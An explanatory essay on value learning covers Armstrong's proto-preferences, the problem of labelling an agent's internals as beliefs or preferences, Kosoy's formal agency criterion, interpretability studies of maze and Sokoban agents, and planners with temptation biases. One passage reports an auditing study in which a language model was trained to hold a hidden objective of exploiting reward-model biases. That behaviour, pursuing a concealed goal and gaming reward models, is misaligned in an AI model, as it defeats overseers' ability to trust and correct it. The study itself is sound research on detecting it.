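Armstrong looks for human preferences in the mental models that people use to judge situations. In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I*, he says that "model" may be too grand a word, since these are usually brief fragments of thought, such as that somebody is being silly or that they won't get promoted with that attitude. Other fragments are about the person's own wants and lapses, such as wanting chocolate now or being irrational around certain people.

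He sees three ways to identify a fragment. An observer might read it directly from the person's head. They might look for regret or surprise, which show that events did not match the person's model. Or they might give more weight to what people say in some circumstances, trusting a sober, relaxed person confiding in an impersonal computer more than an insecurely employed worker speaking on a stage in front of the whole office. Regret, surprise and speech are all behaviour, so an observer who relies on them must first decide which behaviour counts as regret and when people tell the truth. Only direct reading can distinguish two people who behave identically in every situation.

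People often form full or partial models of real or imagined situations and mark some actions or outcomes in them as better than others, or simply as good or bad. In the discussion below *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong calls the model together with the mark a *proto-preference*. The definition also covers preferences about one's own preferences, such as wanting to be more generous, because people can model themselves.

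Armstrong developed the idea into a research agenda, which the Future of Life Institute (2019) described as a kind of IRL in which people supply the assumptions and the machine does most of the inferring. In the agenda, he writes about *partial preferences*, which compare two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, another researcher's sympathetic response, describes them as simple statements that A is better than B, each attached to the model the person was using at the time.

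Suppose an observer could read the proto-preferences of a person who takes cake when it is by the till and salad when the cake is at the back of the canteen. The observer would look at how the person pictures the room on days when the cake is at the back. If the person's picture contains no cake, they have overlooked it. If it contains the cake and they rate the salad as better, they probably give in to temptation when the cake is close.

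The observer might also find conflicting preferences. A person reaching for the cake may mark it as better at that moment, then mark the salad as better an hour later. Both are proto-preferences, and Armstrong is very reluctant to discard any of these. He would rather give one a very low weight, even if the person would reject it on reflection. The marks alone don't determine the weights, so someone still has to set them.

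Nothing in the brain requires an observer to treat these marks as the person's preferences. Armstrong explicitly calls this a normative assumption. Under Theorem 1, an observer can still pair the person's policy with any reward. Deciding to accept only rewards that match something in the person's models excludes most of those pairs.

### Objections

Armstrong's definition of proto-preferences refers to the algorithm's internal structure, so two people with the same policy can have different proto-preferences. A commenter in the same discussion questioned whether the approach avoids the impossibility result, arguing at first that the result applies word for word to preferences of the moment. It would apply if behaviour defined proto-preferences.

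The commenter had a stronger objection to another of Armstrong's proposals, which was to learn the assumptions people use to infer one another's preferences and build those into the machine. Armstrong argued that a machine with those assumptions could work out anybody's values, whereas learning one person's values wouldn't help it work out the next person's. The commenter replied that the way people infer preferences is just as hard to identify as the preferences themselves. They also didn't want a machine to act on their present opinion of what somebody else values, because that opinion might be misinformed or philosophically confused. Armstrong agreed that extracting the assumptions was no easier, though he didn't think either task was impossible.

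After Armstrong stated his definition, the commenter called it usefully specific and then considered what a machine could do with a proto-preference once it had found one. A person's model describes their own situation, and a robot in another room needs a model of that room. The robot would therefore need to copy the person's way of building and marking models, which is much more than any single model. The person's models also depend on their senses, reflexes, tools and the people around them, and might stop working if a machine replaced all of these. Someone with mistaken ideas about engineering would pass them on to a machine that borrowed their models, and the machine could then do little better than the person. Because a machine can consider far more actions than a person, it would also often apply the models to strange cases that nobody formed them for.

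Armstrong answered these points together with one example, the thought "if someone is drowning, and helping is easy, I should help them". Words such as "someone" and "drowning" stand for complicated categories with clear central cases and vague edges. A machine would first have to work out what these words refer to in the world. It could then treat the preference as strong in the central cases and much weaker towards the edges, where the would-be helper's views about their own preferences would count for more. Armstrong expects "I should help them" to break down further into a wish that the drowning person be helped and a wish to get the credit. The machine should therefore try to enable the would-be helper to make the rescue and, if it can't, do so itself by whatever means it has, including technology the would-be helper could never have invented.

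This reply works well against the worry about location and part of the worry about error, because the wish that somebody not drown does not depend on where I am standing or what I know about engineering. It works less well against the worry about strange cases, because if preferences fade towards the edges of a category, a machine that searches far from ordinary experience will have little to guide it. The division into helping and taking credit is also what Armstrong expects an observer would find, and a different division would make the machine act differently.

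The commenter also predicted that most neuroscientists would say their theories and data were not good enough to read people's models now or within ten years. Armstrong conceded that he had been glib about neuroscience and that direct reading was, for the moment, closer to "science fiction superpowers". He still thought the definition useful in the meantime. A definition of what people's statements are supposed to report helps a designer recognise when to stop relying on them, for example when people have a reason to lie.

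The commenter's last concern was that the definition leaves some of the original ambiguity, because an observer must still decide which models and which marks belong to the person. For instance, they asked how far reflexes express values. Armstrong said that he didn't currently count reflexes, although a person's attitude towards their own reflexes could count. Another designer could choose differently. Despite these concerns, the commenter said they were more optimistic about this approach to learning values than about any other.

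Alice's models of other people are a harder case. To imagine what another person wants, she has to run something like a small copy of them in her head, with its own models and its own judgements of better and worse. Armstrong's replies did not explain how an observer should distinguish these from hers. The problem arises even in poker. If Alice cares only about money, she will play better if she thinks about what Bob is hoping for, but while she does so, her head contains a model in which Bob's winning is judged good. An observer who mistook that judgement for Alice's own would conclude that she wanted to lose.

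## Deciding which internal part is the preference

Mistaking Alice's model of Bob's hopes for Alice's own wishes is one example of the more general mistake of mislabelling an agent's internal parts. An observer who can follow an agent's program step by step can diagram its modules and their connections, but must still decide how to label each module. Armstrong argues that many sets of labels fit the same diagram, much as many planner-reward pairs fit the same policy.

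### Swapping the labels

In his diagram, observations flow into two boxes, labelled "beliefs" and "preferences", and both feed a third box, labelled "action selector". The first two boxes have the same connections, so their labels could be swapped without changing any arrows.

In the canteen, the swap can change what a helper should order. Suppose the customer's program has two modules, A and B, that each give every dish a number. The selector multiplies the numbers and takes the dish with the larger product.

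| Dish | Module A | Module B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Salad | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |

The customer takes cake. Perhaps A estimates the chance that a dish is fresh and B scores how much the customer would enjoy it fresh. In that case, they love cake but suspect that today's is stale. If the roles are reversed, they prefer salad but don't trust today's. A helper who knows that both dishes are fresh should order cake if B holds the preferences and salad if A does. The selector doesn't show which part holds them, because it multiplies the two outputs and the order doesn't affect the result.

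In a footnote to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), a programme for a mathematical theory of agents, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy suggests trying to recover only the product of an agent's prior beliefs and its preferences, because one can sometimes redefine both together and leave the agent facing an equivalent decision problem. The product is enough to predict what the customer will do, but a helper who knows something the customer doesn't needs the beliefs and preferences separately.

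An observer can also choose how much of the program each label covers. They can limit "beliefs" and "preferences" to parts that merely pass observations along, and call everything else the action selector. Armstrong notes that this is almost exactly the indifferent planner. Expanding "preferences" to cover nearly the whole program produces the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. These labellings are shorter to describe than a sensible one because they don't have to specify the boundaries between modules.

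One reader objected that boundaries between modules add very little to a program's length, and that dividing a program into reusable parts usually makes it shorter. Armstrong replied that the division that shortens a description most is unlikely to be the one that separates preferences from everything else. He was relying on the Occam's razor result. The proven part of that result doesn't establish his claim about people, but it does mean the reader needs some reason to expect the two divisions to coincide.

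### Asking more of a preference

Armstrong's remedy is to set conditions that a module must meet to count as a belief or a preference. He calls these *structural assumptions*, which are broader than normative assumptions because they can concern beliefs and other parts of the agent as well as its values.

One such condition is that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. Suppose the canteen puts up a sign saying the cake has just come out of the oven. If A's number for cake jumps from 0.4 to 0.95 while B's stays at 0.9, then by this condition A holds the beliefs. The condition also counts against a "preferences" module that covers nearly the whole program, because such a module would change with every observation. It doesn't exclude an empty module, which never changes, so the observer must also require preferences to affect what the agent does.

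How quickly something changes is an imperfect guide to whether it is a preference in people. An hour without food can make cake much more appealing, while a religious belief may last a lifetime. Armstrong (2020) points out in *Learning human preferences* that we can describe a hungry person as having a preference for eating that comes and goes, or as having a constant preference for eating when hungry. The constant preference passes the test easily, but only because we chose to describe it that way.

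For beliefs, the observer can require that an estimate correct itself when evidence arrives, as Armstrong proposed for Alice's reading of Bob's manner. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* gives a parallel from neural networks. A neuron that fires at photographs of dogs, including ones quite unlike those in its training data, has at least a superficial connection with dogs, or with photographs of dogs. Brain scans can to some extent do the same for people by showing how the brain handles a particular concept. All these tests compare something inside the agent with something outside it. They are harder to apply to preferences because a liking for cake, unlike an estimate of the cake's freshness, can't be accurate or inaccurate.

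*Beyond algorithmic equivalence* looks for biases in the agent's model of itself. Its example is an agent whose valuation of an object depends on a random number it has just seen, like the people whose bids for goods shifted with their social security numbers. When the agent makes long-term plans, it predicts its own later valuations without including the random number. An observer could infer from this that the number's influence is a bias. But people also fail to foresee things they turn out to like, so an influence missing from someone's self-model may be a preference they haven't noticed.

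Other people's judgements can supply assumptions too. *Humans interpreting humans* proposes that one person's model of another is informative about the other's actual preferences and rationality. Nearly everyone agrees that a stranger who turns red, shouts and throws a punch is probably angry, that drunk people are worse at carrying out long-term plans, and that somebody who confides an intimate secret probably trusts the listener. The paper's explanation is that people assess others with the same mental processes they use on themselves, and that these processes vary little from person to person.

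This kind of agreement could come from a shared mistake as easily as from shared insight. A commenter added that what people think are their goals may only be signals. When one human is angry with another, both know what that means, but an outsider would still have to ask whether the anger was a passing tantrum, a joke or a commitment to kill.

### How many assumptions would be enough

If a few such assumptions could isolate a person's preferences, the theorems about planner-reward pairs would matter little in practice. Armstrong describes an optimistic scenario in which this happens and a pessimistic one in which it doesn't.

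In the optimistic scenario, designers label a few examples for a learning algorithm. They might tell it that a particular case of anchoring is a bias, that people are at least weakly rational, and that people often fail to think of courses of action they have never seen before. The algorithm generalises from these labels to rough categories of preference, belief and bias. A few labels can't contain much information about any one person, but Armstrong hopes they would let the algorithm use the much larger supply of information in psychology papers, encyclopaedias and novels.

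Without the labels, the algorithm could read all of that literature and learn nothing about how preferences differ from biases. One of the simplest explanations of the literature is that its writers were fully rational and wrote whatever served their purposes, true or not. The algorithm would then treat a paper on anchoring as more behaviour to predict, rather than as a report about how minds work. With a rough idea of what a preference is, it could begin to tell sincere reports from lies, metaphors and exaggerations.

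In the pessimistic scenario, a few examples don't separate the categories because the brain doesn't separate them either. Armstrong has argued that anchoring is formally very close to a preference of taste, while racial bias, hindsight bias and the illusion of control differ from anchoring and from each other. If so, some biases resemble preferences more than they resemble other biases. The brain also reuses its parts. For example, the moral preference for purity reuses some of the emotion of disgust. An algorithm trained on labelled examples would sort those examples correctly but misclassify others. Corrections would make it accurate on slightly more cases, but it would fail again in other areas that nobody had labelled.

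More intelligence would not help in that case, just as it would not help an image classifier trained on wrongly labelled pictures. Copying the human ability to read other people might not help either, because that ability may be as hard to separate from the rest of the brain as the preferences are.

Armstrong illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary alien who studies humans. Her own species speaks most sincerely in public and under strong emotion, so she assumes that humans do too. Plenty of evidence supports her, since people praise the powerful in public and mock them in private, but keep serving them, which matches the praise. If we calmly tell her in private that she is wrong, she will politely agree but discount what we said, because she thinks calm, private remarks carry no weight.

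The story shows how a wrong assumption can survive a lot of evidence, including correction by the people it concerns, but not that an algorithm trained on human labels would start from an assumption so far from ours. The alien's theory could also fail on matters she can check. As one reader suggested, she could find facts that people have a motive to lie about and see whether their public or private statements were more often true.

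Another commenter proposed comparing what people do with what they approve of, to reduce the number of labels needed. If someone's preferences and beliefs are the same when they act as when they judge an action, but some of their biases differ, then any gap between what they do and what they approve of must come from bias. For instance, people discount the future more heavily in their choices than in what they say they want. If the customer takes cake but approves of salad, at least one of the two responses contains a bias. To conclude that the cake is the lapse, the observer must also assume that approval is usually the less biased of the two, and some people approve of salad mainly because others are listening. The commenter expected that the method would still need labels, though perhaps far fewer, and that experiments would be needed to find out how many.

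### A fact about the agent, or a stance towards it

Armstrong's difficulties with labels follow from his general view of preferences. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* (2019), he writes that "agent A has preferences R" is an interpretation of A that somebody chooses for a purpose, not a fact about the world. He builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, in which we predict an object's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. For example, we can predict how a strong Go program's games will end by treating it as trying to win, though we can predict a planet's path well by treating it as a lump of matter.

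Dennett's stance is justified by how well it predicts behaviour, whereas the purpose of Armstrong's *preference stance* is to find out what somebody wants so that we can help them get it. A set of preferences can predict behaviour very well and still be useless for helping. Armstrong accepts that people seem to predict each other better when they attribute sensible goals and familiar biases. He explains this by the empathy that evolution gave us, which makes a human-like interpretation easy for a human to compute. People once explained thunder by an angry god for the same reason, although an angry god is far more complicated than electromagnetism. An observer without our empathy would find it simpler to suppose that humans are fully rational, and in Armstrong's view "it would not be wrong".

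The comment that prompted the essay pointed out that Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that simplicity can't separate a planner-reward pair from its double negation, but not that it can't separate a physical person who competently pursues good outcomes from one who perversely pursues bad ones. If the two were physically different, a detailed enough examination could tell them apart. Armstrong's reply is that they may be one person under two descriptions. That is true of the pairs in the theorem, which share all their behaviour, but it doesn't answer the commenter's question for any two brains that work differently inside.

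Somebody else argued from introspection that they knew their own preferences, so a perfect simulation of their brain had to contain that information somewhere. Armstrong agreed that access to the brain makes the task easier, because an observer can point to a part and say that it registers pleasure or retrieves memories, but he insisted that somebody still has to supply those labels. The objector came to a similar view, saying that one would still have to specify which part of the simulation amounts to feeling that one has preferences, which is much the same problem. They may have conceded too much. Needing a definition before we can find something doesn't make it a mere interpretation, since we also need to define "liver" before we can find one in a body. The exchange does show that the definition has to come from somewhere other than the brain scan.

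Another objection is that no part of the program may correspond to preferences. The program may have parameters a, b, c and d, while the preferences are some function of them that exists only in the minds of onlookers. A search for a part labelled "preferences" would then fail even if the program were perfectly labelled and the onlookers agreed about what the agent wanted. Armstrong answered that the onlookers' function is itself a labelled model at another level, and that a programmer's labels needn't be the most useful ones for everybody. He thereby accepted the objection's main point, that no single part of the program need be the preferences. The observer therefore needs a rule for computing preferences from the internals, and the rule may use many parts at once.

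The same critic argued that labelled examples could teach such a rule without any theory of rational agents. For example, a new factory worker hears a colleague say that a machine is "flooping". After a few weeks of such examples, the worker knows roughly what the word means. Flooping usually involves a certain noise, a loose belt and a gear out of place, though in some cases neither of them could say whether a machine was flooping. An observer with a good predictive model of people could learn "wants to take a walk" in the same way, then "wants to be accepted", and eventually "wants" in general, though some cases would remain unclear.

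This is essentially the optimistic scenario, and it is consistent with the theorem because the examples supply the assumptions that behaviour lacks. The dispute is then about how well the learned concept extends to cases that nobody labelled. Vague boundaries do little harm in a factory, where the worker can ask or hit the machine again. They do more harm in a helper that searches thousands of unusual options for the one its concept rates highest, since it may pick an option that rates highly only because the concept is wrong about it.

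### A formal criterion

Kosoy thinks that behaviour can reveal preferences, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* disagrees with Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Kosoy uses a *utility function*, which scores whole histories of actions and observations and takes the place of a reward function here. Her criterion is part of a proposal she first called PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance), then physicalist superimitation and later computational superimitation. An AI built this way would consider hypotheses about the universe, find the agents in each, identify its user among them, infer the user's utility function and act on it.

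In the PreDCA version, a utility function U is a good candidate for an agent if U is short to describe and few policies chosen at random would do as well by it as the agent does:

score(U) = −log₂ Pr(a random policy does at least as well under U) − K(U).

The first term gives U a higher score the more successful the agent is, and K(U), the length of the shortest program for U, is the penalty for U's complexity. Each candidate's probability is proportional to 2 raised to its score.

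A maze has ten junctions in a row and two ways to turn at each, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 routes. Only one route leads to a piece of cheese, and the agent takes it. The lengths in the table are invented, but their order is reasonable. The last reward needs ten bits to list the turns and two more to specify that the agent should follow them.

| Reward | Routes that do at least as well | Credit (bits) | Length (bits) | Score |
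|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for reaching the cheese | 1 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 0 whatever happens | 1,024 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 for reaching the cheese | 1,024 | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| 1 for following this exact route | 1 | 10 | 12 | −2 |

The zero reward gets no support because every route scores equally well under it, and the negated reward gets none because the agent did as badly as possible under it. The route-following reward gets all ten bits of support, but the length of its description cancels them. Among these four candidates, the cheese reward gets about 99% of the probability.

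*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* replaces the random policies with the simplest policy that does at least as well as the agent, and scores U by the complexity of that policy minus the complexity of U. If U rewards doing exactly what the agent does, only the agent's own policy does as well. Describing U then takes about as many bits as describing the policy, so the score is around zero or below. A policy's agency is the highest score that any utility function gets for that policy. Kosoy interprets this as roughly the number of bits in the policy's description that help make it an agent.

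In the table, the route-following reward trails the cheese reward by 8 bits, or odds of 256 to 1. If the maze had n junctions and the route had no pattern, the gap would be n − 2 bits, which grows without limit. But a reward can specify a route without listing its turns. Suppose the agent finds the cheese in a thousand different mazes of this kind, using a 300-bit program that reads a map. A list of turns would now need 10,000 bits. A reward that contained a copy of the agent's program and gave 1 for obeying it would need only about 306 bits: 300 for the program, 4 to pick out the cheese and 2 for the instruction to follow. Both rewards earn 10,000 bits of credit, so the cheese reward leads by 302 bits, and this gap would be the same after a million mazes.

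The margin is therefore a constant, set by the length of the agent's method for getting what it wants. A margin of 302 bits is decisive, because it gives odds of about 10⁹¹ to 1. If the agent reached the cheese by always turning left, the margin would be only a few bits, and the choice of programming language could reverse it.

Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate pairs also came within a constant of the simplest pair's complexity, but that bound didn't help identify the right pair. Armstrong and Mindermann add the complexity of the planner to that of the reward, so moving the map-reading program from one to the other barely changes the total. Kosoy's criterion counts only the reward's complexity and, instead of counting the planner's, requires the agent to do well by its own goals. This assumption of competence rules out the zero and negated rewards. It doesn't come from behaviour, so it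 is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

The agent needn't be perfect for a reward to earn credit. Suppose that each end of the maze holds one gram of cheese for every turn on the way there that matches the best route. If an agent gets nine grams, only 11 of the 1,024 routes, including its own, do at least as well, so a reward for cheese earns about 6.5 bits of credit. If an agent gets one gram, 1,023 routes do at least as well, so a reward for cheese earns almost nothing, and a reward for avoiding cheese earns about 6.5 bits. If this second agent wants cheese but has a systematic fault that turns it the wrong way, the criterion will classify it as disliking cheese.

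Kosoy doubts that human irrationality is of this kind. She argues in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that people who learn that they have an irrational habit usually change it, unless it is too minor to be worth the effort. She therefore prefers to explain such habits by limited information and computing power, by errors that would vanish under more ideal conditions, or by noise. This account may fit somebody who misjudges a probability, but it fits our canteen customer less well if they know that they give in to cake and still give in again the next day.

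Her proposal may have an answer, because she means "policy" to cover more than visible behaviour. She speculates that a suitable version of the theory would count some of a person's inner life as inputs and outputs, so the customer's deliberation would be evidence as well as their lunch. As she notes, an observer still has to decide whether a person's outputs are muscle movements, signals at the surface of the brain or the cortex, or an inner monologue. She hopes that a mathematical definition of an agent, applied to the computations that the universe is running, will eventually settle this, but says she doesn't know how it would work out for humans.

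Even for ideal agents, nobody has shown that the criterion picks out a single utility function. Kosoy conjectured that if two computable utility functions make the same ideal policy optimal, they must agree locally, up to a positive multiple and an added constant. A later note in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* says the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions might be true. Kosoy also points out that the inference becomes exact only as the agent approaches perfection, and a perfect agent needs no help in choosing. With a less capable agent, errors in the inferred utility function might cancel out whatever the helper gains by pursuing it better. She proposes solving this by giving the helper some other advantage, such as faster hardware or a wider choice of actions.

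*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) defines a related measure and computes it in small experiments. The measure adapts a form of the noisy-rationality model to estimate how far a system is directed at a known utility function, at any member of a class of utility functions, or at a chosen set of variables. In each case the researcher supplies the candidates.

### Goals and plans in trained networks

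Researchers can inspect a trained neural network, edit its internal numbers and run it again, which nobody can do to a person. Ulisse Mini, Peli Grietzer, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues did this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), an early study of a small network that steers a mouse through mazes. In training, the cheese had always been in the top right part of the maze. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the top right corner. They concluded that the network had more than one goal and that the situation determined which it pursued.

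They also found eleven channels, each a grid of internal numbers, that track where the cheese is. By changing numbers in these channels, they could often draw the mouse towards a chosen square. They described this as retargeting the network's goal, but the result also fits the swapped labels. A channel that records the cheese's position looks like a belief, and someone who edits it may be deceiving a mouse that still wants cheese. To call the channel a goal, the researchers had to treat the place the mouse heads for as what it wants, though this distinction doesn't matter for steering the mouse.

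Thomas Bush, Stephen Chung, Usman Anwar and colleagues looked for the planner instead, in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent had no built-in planning procedure. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, on its internal activity to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it.

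The probes could decode these moves before the agent made them, and the decoded route became more accurate as the agent computed for longer. When the researchers wrote a different route into the activity, the agent tended to follow it. The agent also solved more puzzles when it had extra time to compute before moving, and this benefit appeared at about the same point in training as the plans did.

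Bush and colleagues define a plan as an internal representation of future actions that influences what the agent does. The interventions are good evidence for such a plan, because a probe alone might detect information that the agent never uses. But the researchers chose which two quantities to look for, and they already knew the game's reward. They could study the planner because the goal was not in doubt, just as economists inferred tennis servers' beliefs by assuming that the servers wanted to win.

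In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein, Trenton Bricken and colleagues trained a language model to have a secret goal. They first used invented documents to teach it that *reward models*, which score chatbots' answers during training, have many odd biases, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases. The model also exploited other biases from the documents that this training had never rewarded. The researchers took this as evidence that it had a general objective of pleasing reward models rather than a collection of separate habits.

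Four teams who didn't know the objective then tried to discover it. The three with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. Armstrong's levels of access would suggest this result, but the experiment is weak evidence for his theory, because one team's failure within a few days doesn't show that conversation could never be enough. The successful teams also had labels that an observer of a human brain lacks, since their training data included documents that described the biases in plain English.

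Marks and colleagues could declare a team right or wrong because they had installed the objective themselves. They called it an objective because one short description predicted how the model would behave in new cases, which is Dennett's test for the intentional stance. By that test, "wants to please reward models" is a better description than a list of unrelated habits. But the test can't favour that description over a reversed objective paired with a planner that reverses it again, since the two predict the same answers. Nobody in the experiment considered that possibility or needed to, because the teams and the judges already assumed that a model that keeps doing what reward models score highly is trying to please them.

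## Planners with specified biases

Assumptions about how an agent chooses can be left implicit, as they were in that experiment, or written down as a planner. A researcher who writes one down picks a familiar kind of mistake, such as giving in to temptation, and works out how somebody prone to it would choose. The strength of the tendency stays in the model as an unknown number. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each combination of reward and planner after the researcher has seen some behaviour:

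P(reward, planner | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | reward, planner) × P(reward, planner).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The last factor is how plausible the combination seemed beforehand. Any reward still fits any policy given a suitable planner, but the researcher has assigned zero probability to most of those planners, including the indifferent and reversed ones.

### Temptation and false beliefs

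*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) mentions someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model that treats every departure from rationality as random noise could predict this person's smoking well and still get their values wrong. The paper therefore uses planners with two systematic faults, false beliefs and *hyperbolic discounting*.

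An exponential discounter multiplies a reward by the same factor γ for every step of delay. A hyperbolic discounter values a reward r at delay d as

r / (1 + kd),

where k sets how steeply value falls with delay. With k = 1 per day, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 today, so the person would rather have $100 now. But they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, because these are worth $3.44 and $3.23. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind and take the $100.

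The same thing can happen on the way to lunch. Suppose someone values a doughnut at 10 and a salad at 18, k = 1 per step, and the salad bar is three steps beyond the doughnut shop.

| Steps to the doughnut shop | Steps to the salad bar | Value of the doughnut | Value of the salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9 | 1.43 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 6 | 2.50 | 2.57 |
| 2 | 5 | 3.33 | 3.00 |
| 0 | 3 | 10.00 | 4.50 |

The person sets out for a salad and eats a doughnut. An observer who assumes noisy rationality, ignores delay and looks only at what the person eats will infer that they like doughnuts more. If the observer also has a record of lunches ordered in advance, with as many salads as the first record has doughnuts, they will pool the two and infer that the dishes are worth the same. Adding an exponential discount factor γ doesn't help. An exponential discounter compares 10 for the doughnut with 18γ³ for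 the salad at every distance, so no value of γ produces both choices.

An observer who knows that k = 1 can learn much more. If the doughnut is worth 10, the salad must be worth more than 14.3, because the person preferred it from six steps away, and less than 40, because they didn't walk past the shop. If they order by phone and can change the order as they walk, their switch to the doughnut between three steps and two steps away narrows the range to 17.5 to 20.

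What such a person does also depends on whether they see the temptation coming. Evans and colleagues write the value of taking action a in state s, judged from a distance of d steps, as

EU<sub>d</sub>(s, a) = R(s, a) / (1 + kd) + E[EU<sub>d+1</sub>(s′, a′)],

where s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the person expects to take there, and E is an average over the possibilities. A *naive* planner expects to choose a′ by today's valuation, at delay d + 1. A *sophisticated* planner knows that on arrival the delay will be zero, and predicts a′ accordingly.

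The test case is a street map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain. Alice takes the shortest path to the café, passes close to the farther doughnut branch and goes in. This is a mistake whatever she wants, since she would have gone to the nearer branch if she preferred doughnuts and kept walking if she preferred the café. Modelling her as a naive planner explains the mistake. Beth has similar tastes but is a sophisticated planner, so she takes a longer route to the café that avoids the doughnut shops.

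Given Alice's walk, the model infers either that her choices are very noisy or that she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, but not by enough to have resisted them. Beth's walk becomes more ambiguous if the noodle shop is closed and she may not know it. She may have been avoiding temptation, or have set out for noodles and settled for the café. The model keeps both explanations and correctly links her preference for noodles to what she believed about the shop. If she was sure it was open, she must value noodles a lot, but if she knew it was closed, her walk is no evidence of how much she values them.

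In a third case, a person goes twice to the doughnut chain and once to the café by Beth's route. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for doughnuts and treats the café trip as noise. The full model gives a 59% probability that the person prefers the café, and a higher one if the researcher assigns a lower prior probability to very noisy choice.

### Checking the model against people

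Evans and colleagues asked people to interpret the same walks. In one experiment, 120 people saw earlier trips suggesting that the walker liked the café, and learned that the walker knew the area. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. Another 71 people, without this background, wrote their own explanations. False beliefs and ordinary preferences ranked above temptation, and the model's top three explanations were the same as theirs.

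When 50 people saw the three trips, 54% thought that the walker preferred the café. The margin of error is seven percentage points, so this doesn't establish that most people would give that answer. The result is close to the model's 59%, but the match is less impressive than it looks because 54% is the share of people who gave the answer, while 59% is how confident a single observer should be in it.

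Alice is an invented figure on a map, so nobody could check whether she preferred the café. The experiments show only that the model's assumptions roughly match people's. Evans and colleagues themselves call for a better standard than human judgement.

The most important assumption in this approach is that the reward before discounting is the preference and the discounting is the bias. Every walk on the map also fits another account, in which the person knows what they want at the shop door and was wrong, when six steps away, about what they would enjoy.

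### When a bias helps the observer

We can learn more about the salad's value from the tempted walker than from a perfectly rational one. Someone with the same tastes who didn't discount would walk to the salad bar every time, which would show only that the salad is worth more than 10.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan examined how general this effect is. They started from the *Bellman update*, the step that a standard planning algorithm repeats until it knows the value V of every state:

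V(s) ← max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

The sum runs over possible next states s′, and P is the probability of reaching each one. They then altered one part of the update at a time. Limits on attention and search are a separate family of models.

| Part of the update | What the biased person does instead | Resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Sometimes takes a worse action | Random error |
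| Probabilities | Misjudges how chance events will turn out | Optimism, pessimism, illusion of control |
| Reward | Feels losses and gains on a distorted scale | Loss aversion |
| Adding up over time | Attends to the best moment, not the total | Neglect of duration |
| Discounting | Looks only a few steps ahead, or discounts hyperbolically | Short-sightedness |

The experiments used simulated people, because nobody has an independent record of a real person's reward to check an inference against. The experiments covered 20 random MDPs with 64 candidate rewards each, and measured how much probability an observer who knew the exact bias would give to the true reward. With each bias set to its best strength for inference, every bias except loss aversion led to better inferences than perfect rationality did, and optimism helped most. Many other strengths made the inferences worse.

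In a driving simulation with four candidate rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so the observer learned almost nothing about the reward. A driver who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to them, and merged normally otherwise. Seeing which of these the driver did gave the observer about as much information as one yes-or-no answer.

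They also prove that noisy rationality can be more informative than perfect rationality by an arbitrarily large margin. A perfectly rational person in the canteen takes cake every day, whether it is worth 0.1 more than salad or 10 more. A noisily rational person takes cake more often when the gap is larger, so an observer who knows β can work out the gap from how often they choose each.

All these gains require the observer to have the right model. Treating a biased person as noisily rational could be worse than ignoring their behaviour.

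### People who are still learning

The planners so far are fixed, but people also make mistakes because they are still learning what they like. Someone new to a film service may watch a few romances and documentaries before discovering that they prefer thrillers, and a system that assumed every early choice reflected their preferences would misjudge them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from the learner's choices without seeing the rewards the learner receives.

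The first of two assumptions about the learner is that it is *no-regret*, meaning that it may make any mistakes as long as its average loss per choice, compared with always taking the best option, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then do nearly as well as the learner by guessing that the learner's last choice is the best option. But the observer can't in general learn anything about the other options. A learner who takes cake every day has no regret whether cake is much better than salad or the two are equally good. Any method of guessing the size of the gap will therefore be wrong by a fixed amount, day after day, in at least one of these cases.

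The other assumption is that the learner chooses by the noisy-rationality formula, using their current estimate of the reward, and that this estimate converges on the truth. The observer counts how often the learner has taken each option and inverts the formula:

R<sub>t</sub>(a) = (1/β) [ln p<sub>t</sub>(a) − average of ln p<sub>t</sub>],

where p<sub>t</sub>(a) is the share of choices before time t that went to option a, and the average runs over all the options. With β = 1 and cake on 80% of days, this gives 0.69 for cake and −0.69 for salad, the familiar gap of 1.39.

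Early exploration distorts these shares, but its effect fades. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the learner's total error about the reward over T choices grows no faster than √T, then with high probability the observer's total error grows no faster than about √T times a logarithm. Ignoring the logarithm, a hundred times as many choices reduces the bound on the observer's average error to a tenth.

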